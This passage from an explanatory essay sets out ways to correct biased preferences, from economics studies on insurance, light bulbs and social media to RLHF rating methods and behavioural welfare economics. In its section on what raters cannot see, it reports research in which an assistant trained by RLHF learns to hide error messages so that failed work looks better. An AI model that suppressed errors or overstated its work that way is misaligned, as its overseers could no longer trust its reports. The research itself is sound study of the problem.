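The correction matters for policy because the firm later dropped the generous plan. Handel and Kolstad estimated that the extra financial risk would cost the average employee $511 using the records alone, $148 after allowing for inertia and $62 in the full model. But people who pay more of their own bills use less care, which saves money if the care was worth little. Under the model with inertia alone, dropping the plan is worthwhile only if a 1% rise in the price of care reduces its use by at least 0.28%. Under the full model, the threshold is 0.178%. A well-known RAND Corporation experiment found a reduction of about 0.18%, so the correction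 is just enough to change the decision.

That result also depends on the assumption that the care people give up has no value to them. If they value it at the share of the cost they would have paid under the cheaper plan, the thresholds rise to 0.407% and 0.258%. Dropping the plan then fails the test with or without the correction.

### Telling shoppers what a light bulb costs

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, gave people facts they had been missing about light bulbs and had them choose again. At the time, a compact fluorescent bulb used a quarter of the electricity of a traditional incandescent one and lasted much longer, but most American sockets that could take one still held another kind of bulb. Buyers might have disliked fluorescent bulbs, or they might not have known how much money the bulbs would save them.

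The online experiment had 1,533 participants, recruited by a survey organisation to represent the United States. Each had $10 to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and four incandescent ones at 15 pairs of prices. Some participants then read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, while the control group read facts about light-bulb sales. Everyone chose again at the same prices, except that a small group had skipped the first round, to check that people were not just repeating their earlier answers. One randomly selected choice became a real purchase, so participants had a reason to answer truthfully.

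Before reading anything, participants would pay an average of $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulb than for the incandescent package. The cost information raised this premium by $2.30. When both packages cost the same, the information increased the share of people choosing the fluorescent bulb by about 12 percentage points, to 77%.

Allcott and Taubinsky treat the $2.30 as a measure of bias by assuming that the information was a *pure nudge*, meaning that it fully informed people, drew their attention to energy costs, and did nothing else. They acknowledge that this assumption may be the greatest weakness of their approach. For instance, participants might have guessed that the researchers wanted them to buy fluorescent bulbs. To test for this, the researchers also told some of the informed group that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up. The information's effect on them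 was not detectably different, which makes guessing a less likely explanation.

The size of the correction also depends on the value assigned to the preferences of people who chose the same type of bulb at every price, which were too strong for the experiment to measure. Allcott and Taubinsky assumed that these people valued their favourite at $15 more than the alternative. Assuming $12 instead would reduce the average effect to $1.98, and assuming $20 would increase it to $2.83.

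Even the same choices can yield different estimates of the bias. When the two bulbs cost about the same, the information increased the fluorescent bulb's market share about as much as a $0.94 discount would have. But people who had initially preferred incandescent bulbs by up to a dollar raised their valuation of the fluorescent bulb by $2.11 on average. The two figures differ because the effect varied widely from person to person, and market shares can't be used to measure how far each person's valuation moved. A researcher with only sales data would have underestimated the bias of these buyers by more than half.

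In a second experiment, researchers randomly gave customers in a large home-improvement retailer's shops information, discounts, both or neither. The information had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs people bought, and the researchers could rule out an effect of much more than 5 percentage points with 90% confidence. Customers in the control group could already find some information in the shop, so those the researchers informed may have had less to learn. Some may also have been too distracted to take in what they heard. The online participants, by contrast, spent a median of over two minutes on the cost information and had to answer a question about it.

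Allcott and Taubinsky conclude that a subsidy of about $3 per fluorescent bulb might be justified, but that poor information and inattention alone do not justify banning incandescent bulbs. Many participants still wanted incandescent bulbs after learning what they cost to run. A program that assumed every buyer of an incandescent bulb was unaware of the running costs would get these people's preferences wrong.

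### Limits that people set for themselves

Information is unlikely to help someone who already knows that they use their phone too much. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied this problem in *Digital Addiction* (2021), with about 2,000 American adults recruited through ads on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily limit for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and participants usually could not override them immediately.

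People set these limits before the temptation arrives. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set ones that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on the six apps than the control group. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which suggests that they expected to need it.

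The researchers estimate that removing self-control problems entirely would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because it also includes the effect of accumulated habits. In the fitted model, each lapse leads to further use. The researchers measured habit by paying another random group $2.50 for each hour it cut from its use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted, and was still 19 minutes below the control group's in the next three weeks and 12 minutes below in the three after that. Using social media today therefore seems to increase the desire to use it later.

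About half of the correction therefore comes from the model and not directly from what participants did with their limits. The model assumes that the limits remove all self-control problems. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song call this conservative, because if the limits removed only part of the problem, the whole problem would be larger than they estimate. The model also assumes that demand changes linearly with price and that habits fade at a constant rate. The surveys also guided participants towards limits that matched the screen time they had said would be ideal, so the benchmark combines an advance choice with a stated preference. The researchers expect that the limits would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

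People also differ widely from the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A recommender system that subtracted 48 minutes from everyone would correct far too much for some people and far too little for others. According to the brief, the data also predate the rapid growth of short videos, which may have changed how addictive these apps are.

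Someone can overuse a product and still value it highly. The brief puts the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across American users. Estimates of the benefit to users of individual platforms range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. On these figures, people's corrected preference would be to use social media less, but still use it a lot.

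*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the feed chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with a chronological feed. The algorithm's feed contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents. When asked, users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced anger and hostility, but it also risked showing people more of what they already agreed with. What users engage with therefore differs from what they say they want, but the study doesn't establish which is closer to an unbiased preference.

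### What another benchmark would change

The table compares the main estimates. The corrected price premium is the average starting value plus the average effect of information. The minutes of use are calculated from the fact that 48 minutes is 31% of the total.

| Study | Quantity | Uncorrected | Corrected | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker | Utility of a condition, for a patient indifferent at p = 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 | Model of bias, with parameters from another study |
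| Handel and Kolstad | Largest loss accepted for an even chance of $1,000 | $367 ($812 with inertia) | $913 | Model of a fully informed employee who expects no extra hassle |
| Allcott and Taubinsky | Extra amount people would pay for a fluorescent bulb | $2.90 | $5.20 | Choice after information |
| Allcott and colleagues | Daily use of six apps | 155 minutes | 107 minutes | Limits set in advance, extended by a model of habit |

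The corrected health utility depends on the source of the parameters. Correcting with the values that best reconciled the Murcia students' answers about 38 years in the milder state would lower the patient's utility from 0.90 to 0.75, instead of to 0.65.

A different benchmark could reverse the advice on light bulbs. If the right choice were the bulb with the lowest lifetime cost, the fluorescent bulb would be worth about $40 more, and the average participant's mistake would be many times larger than $2.30. Anyone who still bought incandescent bulbs after reading the cost information would count as mistaken, and a ban on them would look much better. The US government relied on savings of this kind when it analyzed its lighting standards, and estimated them at $27 billion to $64 billion over 30 years.

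In the insurance study, if the hassle of the cheaper plan turned out to be real, the estimate of risk aversion would stay the same, but the estimated cost of dropping the generous plan would rise. The median employee acted as if each extra hour of hassle cost $119. One extra hour of real hassle would therefore almost triple the cost of dropping the plan, from $62 for financial risk alone to $181.

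The social media result depends most on which of a person's choices the researcher trusts. If the researcher trusts the choice made at the moment of use, there is no overuse to correct. If the standard is instead how people feel, the evidence for a correction is weak. Paying people to cut down raised a well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. The limits raised it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from no effect.

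## How is bias corrected in the ratings that train language models?

The economists corrected one quantity at a time, so they could look for a benchmark that suited it. The ratings that train a language model cover all kinds of questions, so a correction has to adjust individual ratings or change how people give them.

In RLHF, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. A neural network called the reward model gives every answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it tries to reduce

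loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))))

which is the Boltzmann formula with a minus sign and a logarithm, and β is usually fixed at 1. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Bias enters with the comparisons. If raters tend to pick the more confident of two answers even when it is wrong, the reward model gives points for confidence, and the language model learns to sound confident.

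### Giving less weight to suspect choices

Horter and colleagues illustrate the problem using a well-known puzzle about a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. People have to say which is more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

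Their method asks a language model, acting as a judge, how likely it is that the rater's chosen answer reflects a bias. This probability, D, sets a separate β for each comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice that looks biased (D = 0.9) gets a β of about 0.018, and one that looks sound (D = 0.1) gets about 0.982.

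Suppose three raters choose the biased answer to the Linda puzzle and one chooses the sound answer. With β fixed at 1, the loss is lowest when the biased answer leads by ln 3, or about 1.1. With the varying β, it is lowest when the sound answer leads by about 3.6. It would take about 55 biased choices for every sound one to put the biased answer back in front. The result depends on the judge, however:

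| How the judge scores the choices | Answer that comes out ahead | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| No judge, β fixed at 1 | Biased | 1.1 |
| Correctly (0.9 for biased, 0.1 for sound) | Sound | 3.6 |
| Can't tell them apart (0.5 for both) | Biased | 2.2 |
| The wrong way round | Biased | 5.8 |

This method can reverse a ranking because its β depends on which answer the rater chose, whereas no single β could have corrected the smoker's craving. In one test, Horter and colleagues had the judge base its scores only on whether a question was likely to provoke a bias, so both choices got the same β. The trained model then gave the right answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β. When the judge based its scores only on the chosen answer, the model was right 54.6% of the time.

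A varying β no longer describes how raters choose. At a lead of 3.6, the formula gives a 97% chance of choosing the sound answer and a 48% chance of choosing the biased one, but the two should add up to 100%. In practice, β weights each piece of evidence. The lead also depends on the settings. With k = 30 and θ = 0.4, which Horter and colleagues used for their larger dataset, the same four choices would give the sound answer a lead of about 14.6. The method may therefore rank two answers correctly without measuring how strongly anyone prefers one to the other.

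### Tests on questions with known answers

The larger dataset, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to two answers, one sound and one biased, and wrote the ratings themselves, usually favoring the biased answer in three ratings out of four. They trained a reward model on these ratings, then used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. Before this training, the language model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time. The table shows how often it did so afterwards.

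| Biased choices per sound choice | Fixed β = 1 | Varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased choices to one, other fixed values of β and random values did as badly as a β of 1. Varying β improves the score by a large amount, but with five biased choices to one, the result is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. On a second dataset, BRU, the method scored 49.2%, 8.3 points better than the untrained model. That test had only 21 questions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

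The gains came almost entirely from biases that the judge could recognise. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias where the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds where it was right less than 55% of the time. The model trained with a fixed β already chose the biased answer almost every time, so it could hardly get worse. This weakens the case for the encouragement that Horter and colleagues take from a poor judge doing no further damage. If the ratings were evenly split, a judge that was often wrong could do harm.

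For each bias in CogBias, the researchers checked the judge on 20 labelled examples and reversed its scores if it consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one. They also chose k and θ by testing which values worked best on questions with known answers. This takes much less labelling than a full dataset would, but somebody still has to decide in advance which answers are biased.

Real ratings could be harder to correct than the simulated ones. In the three-to-one test, every training question had one sound choice that the method could weight more heavily. If all the real raters make the same mistake on a question, there may be no sound choice to weight, and the method would have to rely on what the reward model had learned from other questions.

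The tests also measure whether a model gives right answers, which is different from giving people what they want. The answer to the Linda puzzle follows from the laws of probability, whatever the rater's values, but no such law settles whether a reply to a grieving person should be warm or blunt. A judge that treated a preference for warmth as a bias would reduce the influence of the raters who had it, and an answer key couldn't show whether that was a mistake. Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism, and say they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long found people to be less rational.

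### Ratings that may not reflect a preference

Horter and colleagues assume that raters have true preferences, which a bias may hide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some ratings reflect no underlying preference. The paper examines two datasets of real ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. It looks at cases where the same person rated the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs.

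One person rated a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a *non-attitude*, a term from survey research for an answer from someone with no real opinion. Another person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers count this as a *constructed preference*, which a person forms when asked. The reply might seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind.

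They classified 44 cases in which a rater had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be confusion about the task, and one to be a genuine but unsettled view. These labels are based on the researchers' reading of the material, since nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking. All 44 cases are inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

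In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Random inconsistency would average out over many raters, but this inconsistency did not. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

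The new verdicts may not be better. A rater who gives 100 to every prompt that sounds dangerous is perfectly consistent, while one who uses the whole scale has more room to vary. Filtering for consistency might therefore favour strict raters over careful ones, and the verdicts would then have changed partly because stricter raters remained. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

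Consistency checks also miss raters who interpret the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may rate consistently. Their disagreement would look like a difference in values, although they are answering different questions.

### What the rater can't see

A rater with settled preferences and sound reasoning can still give misleading feedback when they can't see all of the AI system's work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean that the installation failed or that the assistant never tried.

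Suppose an installation succeeds half the time (all numbers here are invented). The rater values a success at 6, no attempt at 0, a failure with visible errors at −5 and a hidden failure at −6, which is worse because nobody will know it needs fixing. If she thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, she scores it at −3. On average, the assistant's options compare as follows.

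| What the assistant does | How good it looks to the rater | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 1.5 | 0 |
| Does not try | −3 | 0 |

RLHF trains the assistant to do what looks best, so it learns to hide errors. It would stop hiding them if the rater believed that an empty log meant a hidden failure more than five times in six. But a suspicious rater can cause a different problem. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the assistant fills the log with details that the rater would prefer not to read, because otherwise she might assume that it had done nothing. They prove that if the record of events contains no randomness, any policy that is best under RLHF but not truly best must lead raters to overestimate its work by more than the best policy would, accept a worse result so that they underestimate its work by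 less, or do both.

A researcher who knows what the rater believes can correct the formula by replacing the value of what happened with the value the rater expects, given what she saw. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four versions of their examples. The standard method failed in all four, but the corrected one found the best policy in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the ratings had not fully determined the reward.

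The remaining ambiguity comes from outcomes that look identical to the rater. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the rater thinks both equally likely and scores a success at 6, that score fits a reward of 6 in either case, but it also fits rewards of 106 with errors suppressed and −94 without, which also average 6. An assistant trained on the second pair would suppress errors, even though the model of the rater's beliefs was correct.

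Nobody could write down a real rater's beliefs about every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of a smaller number of features. They recall an early experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball. In their model, a rating is a sum over features:

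rating = Σ (how strongly the rater believes the feature is present) × (how much the rater values it)

If the rater believes the hand is fully grasping the ball and no other features are involved, the program credits a rating of 5 to grasping. It can then reward a real grasp and give nothing for a hand in the wrong place. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the value of every possible behaviour if the rater's beliefs vary enough across examples to cover the combinations of features that can occur. They suggest using a large AI model's internal features to approximate the rater's, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

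### What the rater expects the system to do next

Raters may also judge a behaviour by what they think the system will do afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Even if two people both want a quick and safe journey, one who trusts the car's driving might prefer the cliff road, while one who doubts it might prefer the inland road.

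Their model replaces the reward in the Boltzmann formula with the *advantage* of each action. The advantage is how much better an action is than the system's usual behaviour, assuming the system then acts as the rater expects. A program that ignored these expectations could mistake the rater's doubts about the car for a dislike of speed.

Dandekar and colleagues also argue that raters should hold whatever expectations lead to the best possible system after training. They prove that, in a simple setting where training follows every comparison, misjudging the value of actions by up to δ lowers the system's total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, for example, a misjudgment of 1 could lower the total reward by up to 10.

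They tested this in a grid of 49 squares with cliffs, where the trained agent made a random move some of the time. When it moved at random half the time, it earned an average reward of −8.45 with ratings based on the assumption of a perfect agent, and −7.36 with ratings based on the correct error rate. Assuming the correct rate also worked best at error rates of 0% and 30%. But at 10%, the agent earned 1.47 with the correct assumption and 3.11 with the assumption that it was perfect. Accurate expectations therefore generally, but not always, produce the best training data.

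A study with people suggests that such expectations affect ratings. Some participants first saw a video of a simulated car driving well, and others saw it drift across lanes and crash. All then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video.

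The result also comes from a selected set of answers. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the researchers' checks, and the main analysis used only the answers people gave with extremely high confidence. Watching a crash may also have made some people more worried about accidents in general, although their written comments suggest they lowered their opinion of this particular car.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of videos showing what the current system does. They distinguish this from manipulation, in which a company might hide the system's failures to get the ratings it wants. The two could look the same to a rater, who has no way of knowing how the company chose the videos.

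### Changing how people answer

A researcher can teach people to follow a formula instead of fitting the formula to them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants compared short clips from a driving game in which each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50.

Two reasonable ways of comparing clips can give opposite answers. Suppose a car starts ten moves from the goal. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects three coins, for a total of 0. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal and earns −3. Someone who adds up the points in each clip prefers the first. Someone who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the second, because that car can still finish with 40 points, while the first car is now 13 moves from the goal and can finish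 with 37 at most. With β = 1, a person using either method has a 95% chance of choosing the clip that method favours. A program built to assume the wrong method would infer the wrong values from the person's choice.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of making people's judgments match the program's assumptions. Showing people the relevant totals worked well, but it requires knowing the reward that RLHF is used to discover. Training them in one way of judging also worked well in the same game, but it had no clear effect when they had to apply it to a new task, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings but not others.

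The researchers say that these methods change how a person expresses their reward function without changing the function itself. This claim is easy to accept in a game, where the rules set the value of each coin, but harder to check when people rate advice or political answers, because training them to judge in a certain way might also change what they care about. The methods are also less relevant to most current ratings of chatbots, since the two ways of judging usually coincide when a rater compares single replies rather than longer sequences of actions.

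Even so, the wording of questions and instructions can affect ratings of single replies. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a survey and partly content moderation, and should meet high transparency standards for both. They studied OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that companies disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to evaluate the resulting systems from a range of viewpoints. Anyone trying to correct a published model's bias would need to know what its raters saw and what instructions they received.

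### Training towards a biased curve

*KTO*, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, uses a psychological bias to define the training goal. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapt the reference point and the curved value function of prospect theory. Their method needs only a mark of "good" or "bad" for each answer, and it trains the language model to increase

value of a good answer = λ_D / (1 + exp(−c(r − z)))

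value of a bad answer = λ_U / (1 + exp(−c(z − r)))

Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give the answer than it was before this training, and z, the reference point, is an average of r over the model's own answers. The number c controls how quickly the curve flattens. (Ethayarajh and colleagues call it β, but it isn't the rationality parameter.) At c = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, raising r for a good answer from z to z + 10 adds 0.23 to the answer's value, and raising it another 10 adds only 0.15.

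In experiments on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as or better than direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's curve with a straight line, one model's score on a set of hard reasoning problems fell from 52.6% to 6.1%. This is evidence that the curve helps with training, but it doesn't show that people's real interests follow the same curve.

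KTO also tends to ignore answers that are very far from the reference point, which can protect it from occasional mislabelled examples but may not protect it from a bias that most raters share. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters contradict one another and λ_D equals λ_U, KTO's update favours the majority's answer. This is useful if the minority's choices are random mistakes, but if there were three biased raters for every sound one, the update would favour the biased answer.

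Bleichrodt and colleagues use prospect theory's curve to correct patients' answers, whereas KTO maximises a curve of the same general kind. By default, KTO leaves out loss aversion, because λ_D and λ_U are both 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the numbers of good and bad examples, giving somewhat more weight to the good ones usually worked best. They suggest that the reverse may be better for tasks such as preventing toxic language. Setting λ_U to 2.25 and λ_D to 1 would add roughly the same loss aversion that Bleichrodt and colleagues removed from patients' answers.

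## Who decides that a choice was a mistake?

Bleichrodt and colleagues correct patients' answers for loss aversion because they regard it as an error. An analyst who thought loss aversion was part of what the patient wants would correct only for distorted probabilities, and would give the patient who was indifferent at 90% a score of 0.81 instead of 0.65. As with the smoker, no one can tell from the patient's choices which view is right.

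Loss aversion could be an error or a value. A patient may overestimate how bad a loss will feel, which is a factual mistake about her future. Or losses may hurt her more than equal gains please her, in which case her answer is accurate. She may also object to losing what she has, regardless of how she expects to feel. *Behavioural welfare economics*, which studies how to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent, has produced several competing ways to decide whether such a preference is a mistake.

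### One mug, two prices

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students, the "sellers", a coffee mug and asked how much money they would want for it. Other students, the "choosers", were given no mug and said, for a range of sums, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with cash, but the median value they put on the mug was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers. The usual explanation is that sellers see giving up the mug as a loss, while choosers see going without one as a missed gain.

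Suppose Ana would behave like the median seller if she owned the mug and like the median chooser if she didn't. As a seller, she would refuse $5 for the mug, but as a chooser, she would take $5 over the mug. An assistant that sells her unwanted belongings needs to know whether to accept $5 for it, and her choices support both answers.

### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid calling either choice a mistake. Roughly, they rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. In both situations, Ana would choose the mug over $2 and $9 over the mug, so the mug ranks above $2 and below $9. Between $3.12 and $7.12 her choices conflict, so the method does not rank the mug against amounts in that range.

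Under weak assumptions, these rankings are provably never circular, and no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. Because the method is this cautious, it gives no ranking at $5, where loss aversion makes a difference.

The method can rank more options if the analyst discards some choices, and the clearest reason to discard a choice is that the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. Their stepping out does not show that they wanted to be hit. If Ana refused $5 because she wrongly believed the mug was a valuable antique, an analyst could discard that refusal and rank $5 above the mug. But if she knew it was an ordinary mug, the analyst would keep both her choices.

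The rule about misunderstanding is harder to apply when Ana wrongly predicts her own feelings. She understands "selling the mug" if it means only handing it over for money, but she may have misunderstood it if it includes how she will feel afterwards. The rule can't settle which meaning to use, so the analyst has to decide what counts as part of an option before applying it.

Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) explains why the method doesn't produce a full ranking. Other approaches assume that people have well-defined objectives, which their incoherent choices reveal imperfectly. Bernheim and Rangel define welfare directly in terms of choice, so they don't need to assume that Ana has one true price for the mug.

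### Checking the beliefs behind a choice

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin are more willing to call a choice a mistake. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they argue that a choice can reveal a belief, which researchers can sometimes check against the facts.

Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times. Someone can have $10 if the next toss is heads or $9 if it is tails, and she picks tails. If she cares only about the money, she must think the chance of tails is more than 10 in 19, or about 53%. The coin is fair, so her belief is false, and it costs her an average of 50 cents by her own standard. A researcher can call her choice a mistake without questioning her values, but has to assume that she doesn't like tails for its own sake.

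The same approach could work for loss aversion that rests on a forecast. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006), Deborah Kermer and colleagues asked people to predict how they would feel after losing a small gamble. Losing hurt less than people had predicted. If Ana refuses $5 because she expects to miss the mug for weeks, and people in her position forget about it by the next day, she has made the same kind of mistake as the woman betting on tails.

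The evidence covers only small sums, so it gives little reason to think that patients overestimate what it would mean to die in treatment. If Ana simply doesn't like giving up her things, there is no forecast to check. Kőszegi and Rabin's method then doesn't correct her loss aversion, although it can't show that the aversion is a value either.

### Sound rules in the wrong test

A check for mistakes can go wrong if the researcher misunderstands which question the person was answering. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that many supposed biases are sensible rules for the environments in which people use them. He calls this fit between rule and environment *ecological rationality*. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he defends some common intuitions about coin tosses. In a run of 20 tosses, the sequence heads-heads-heads-tails appears at least once about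 75% of the time, compared with about 48% for four heads in a row. Someone who feels that three heads usually end with a tail may have learned this correctly from short runs, but she is still wrong about the next toss, where heads and tails are equally likely.

Gigerenzer makes a similar point about the Linda puzzle in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991). In everyday speech, "probable" can mean "plausible", and a feminist bank teller is a plausible description of Linda. When researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people make the error. Some people who "failed" the original puzzle may have given a sound answer about which description was more plausible.

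The argument also applies to losses. Suppose someone has $500 and owes $450 in rent tomorrow. She turns down a coin toss that would win her $150 or lose her $100. The bet is worth $25 on average, but losing it would leave her unable to pay the rent. Avoiding losses is a good rule for anyone with so little money to spare. A program that treats her refusal as a bias and corrects for it would accept bets that could get her evicted.

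The rule looks less useful for the mug, since nothing bad follows from selling it. On this view, loss aversion is neither an error nor a value in general, and the analyst has to judge how well it works in each setting, which still requires a standard of success. It is easy to agree that paying the rent counts as success, but deciding whether Ana does better with a mug or with $5 is the original question.

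### Is there a rational person inside?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject the search for what people would want without their mistakes, which they call *preference purification*. They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology provides no evidence that this inner agent exists.

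One of their arguments concerns a cafeteria customer who takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. Even with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control, she might feel more like eating whatever was in front of her. Her reasoning has to start from what she feels like eating, and no rule of logic requires that to stay the same when someone moves the plates. An economist who insists that she has one true preference is therefore making an extra assumption rather than correcting an error.

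Likewise, a perfectly rational Ana might become attached to a mug when she owns it and want $7.12 for it. The theory of rational choice doesn't imply that her price as a chooser is the real one.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purified preferences don't need an inner agent. Saying what Ana would choose if she knew the mug wasn't an antique is an everyday claim about what someone would do if one fact were different. Hausman also distinguished his position from that of the behavioural economists. He regards preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and only when those people are well informed and judging their own interests. In their rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

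Hausman's reply works well for a false belief, because we know what it would mean to replace that belief with a true one. It helps less with loss aversion. If we imagine Ana without loss aversion, we may be removing one of her own attitudes and asking what a different person would pay.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence. It distinguishes *procedural* rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Preference purification can appeal to structural rationality without describing any rational process inside the person. If Ana herself thinks that owning the mug shouldn't affect its value, her two prices don't fit with that belief, and she has a reason to change something. But she could become consistent by settling on $3.12, $7.12 or any price in between, or by deciding that owning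 something does matter.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that rival approaches differ mainly in which of two principles they use to infer welfare from behaviour. *Normative context-independence* requires that what is good for a person doesn't vary with the context, while *consumer sovereignty* judges it by the person's own choices. Ana's choices vary with the context, so anyone who accepts the first principle has to overrule at least one of them. Accepting both choices would mean that $5 is better for her in one situation and worse in the other.

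### Preferences formed by the question

Ana may also have had no price in mind until someone asked. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared two ways of asking about the same bets. A typical pair looked like this:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
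| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

People often chose the safer bet but named a higher price for the long shot. Of 173 participants, 127 did this in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that this happens because people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

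They later argued that people often construct preferences in this way, as some of the chatbot raters seem to have done. If so, the person had no existing ranking that the choice or the price could have distorted. A program that modelled the supposed distortion and subtracted it would still return a number, but the number wouldn't describe anything the person had wanted beforehand.

This need not apply to every preference. Ana would refuse ten cents for the mug and accept $100, whether she owned it or not. It is most plausible at the prices where her answers conflict, which is also where Bernheim and Rangel decline to rank the mug against the money. But they make no claim about why her answers conflict, so they leave open whether one answer rests on a misunderstanding, while someone who thinks the preference is constructed has no reason to look for a misunderstanding.

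### Letting people judge their own choices

Another option is to show people their inconsistent choices and let them decide. The statistician Leonard Savage did this with his own choices. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave him two choices like the ones below, in which a draw from 100 tickets determines the prize.

| Ticket drawn | First choice: A | First choice: B | Second choice: C | Second choice: D |
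|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million | Nothing |
| 2–11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
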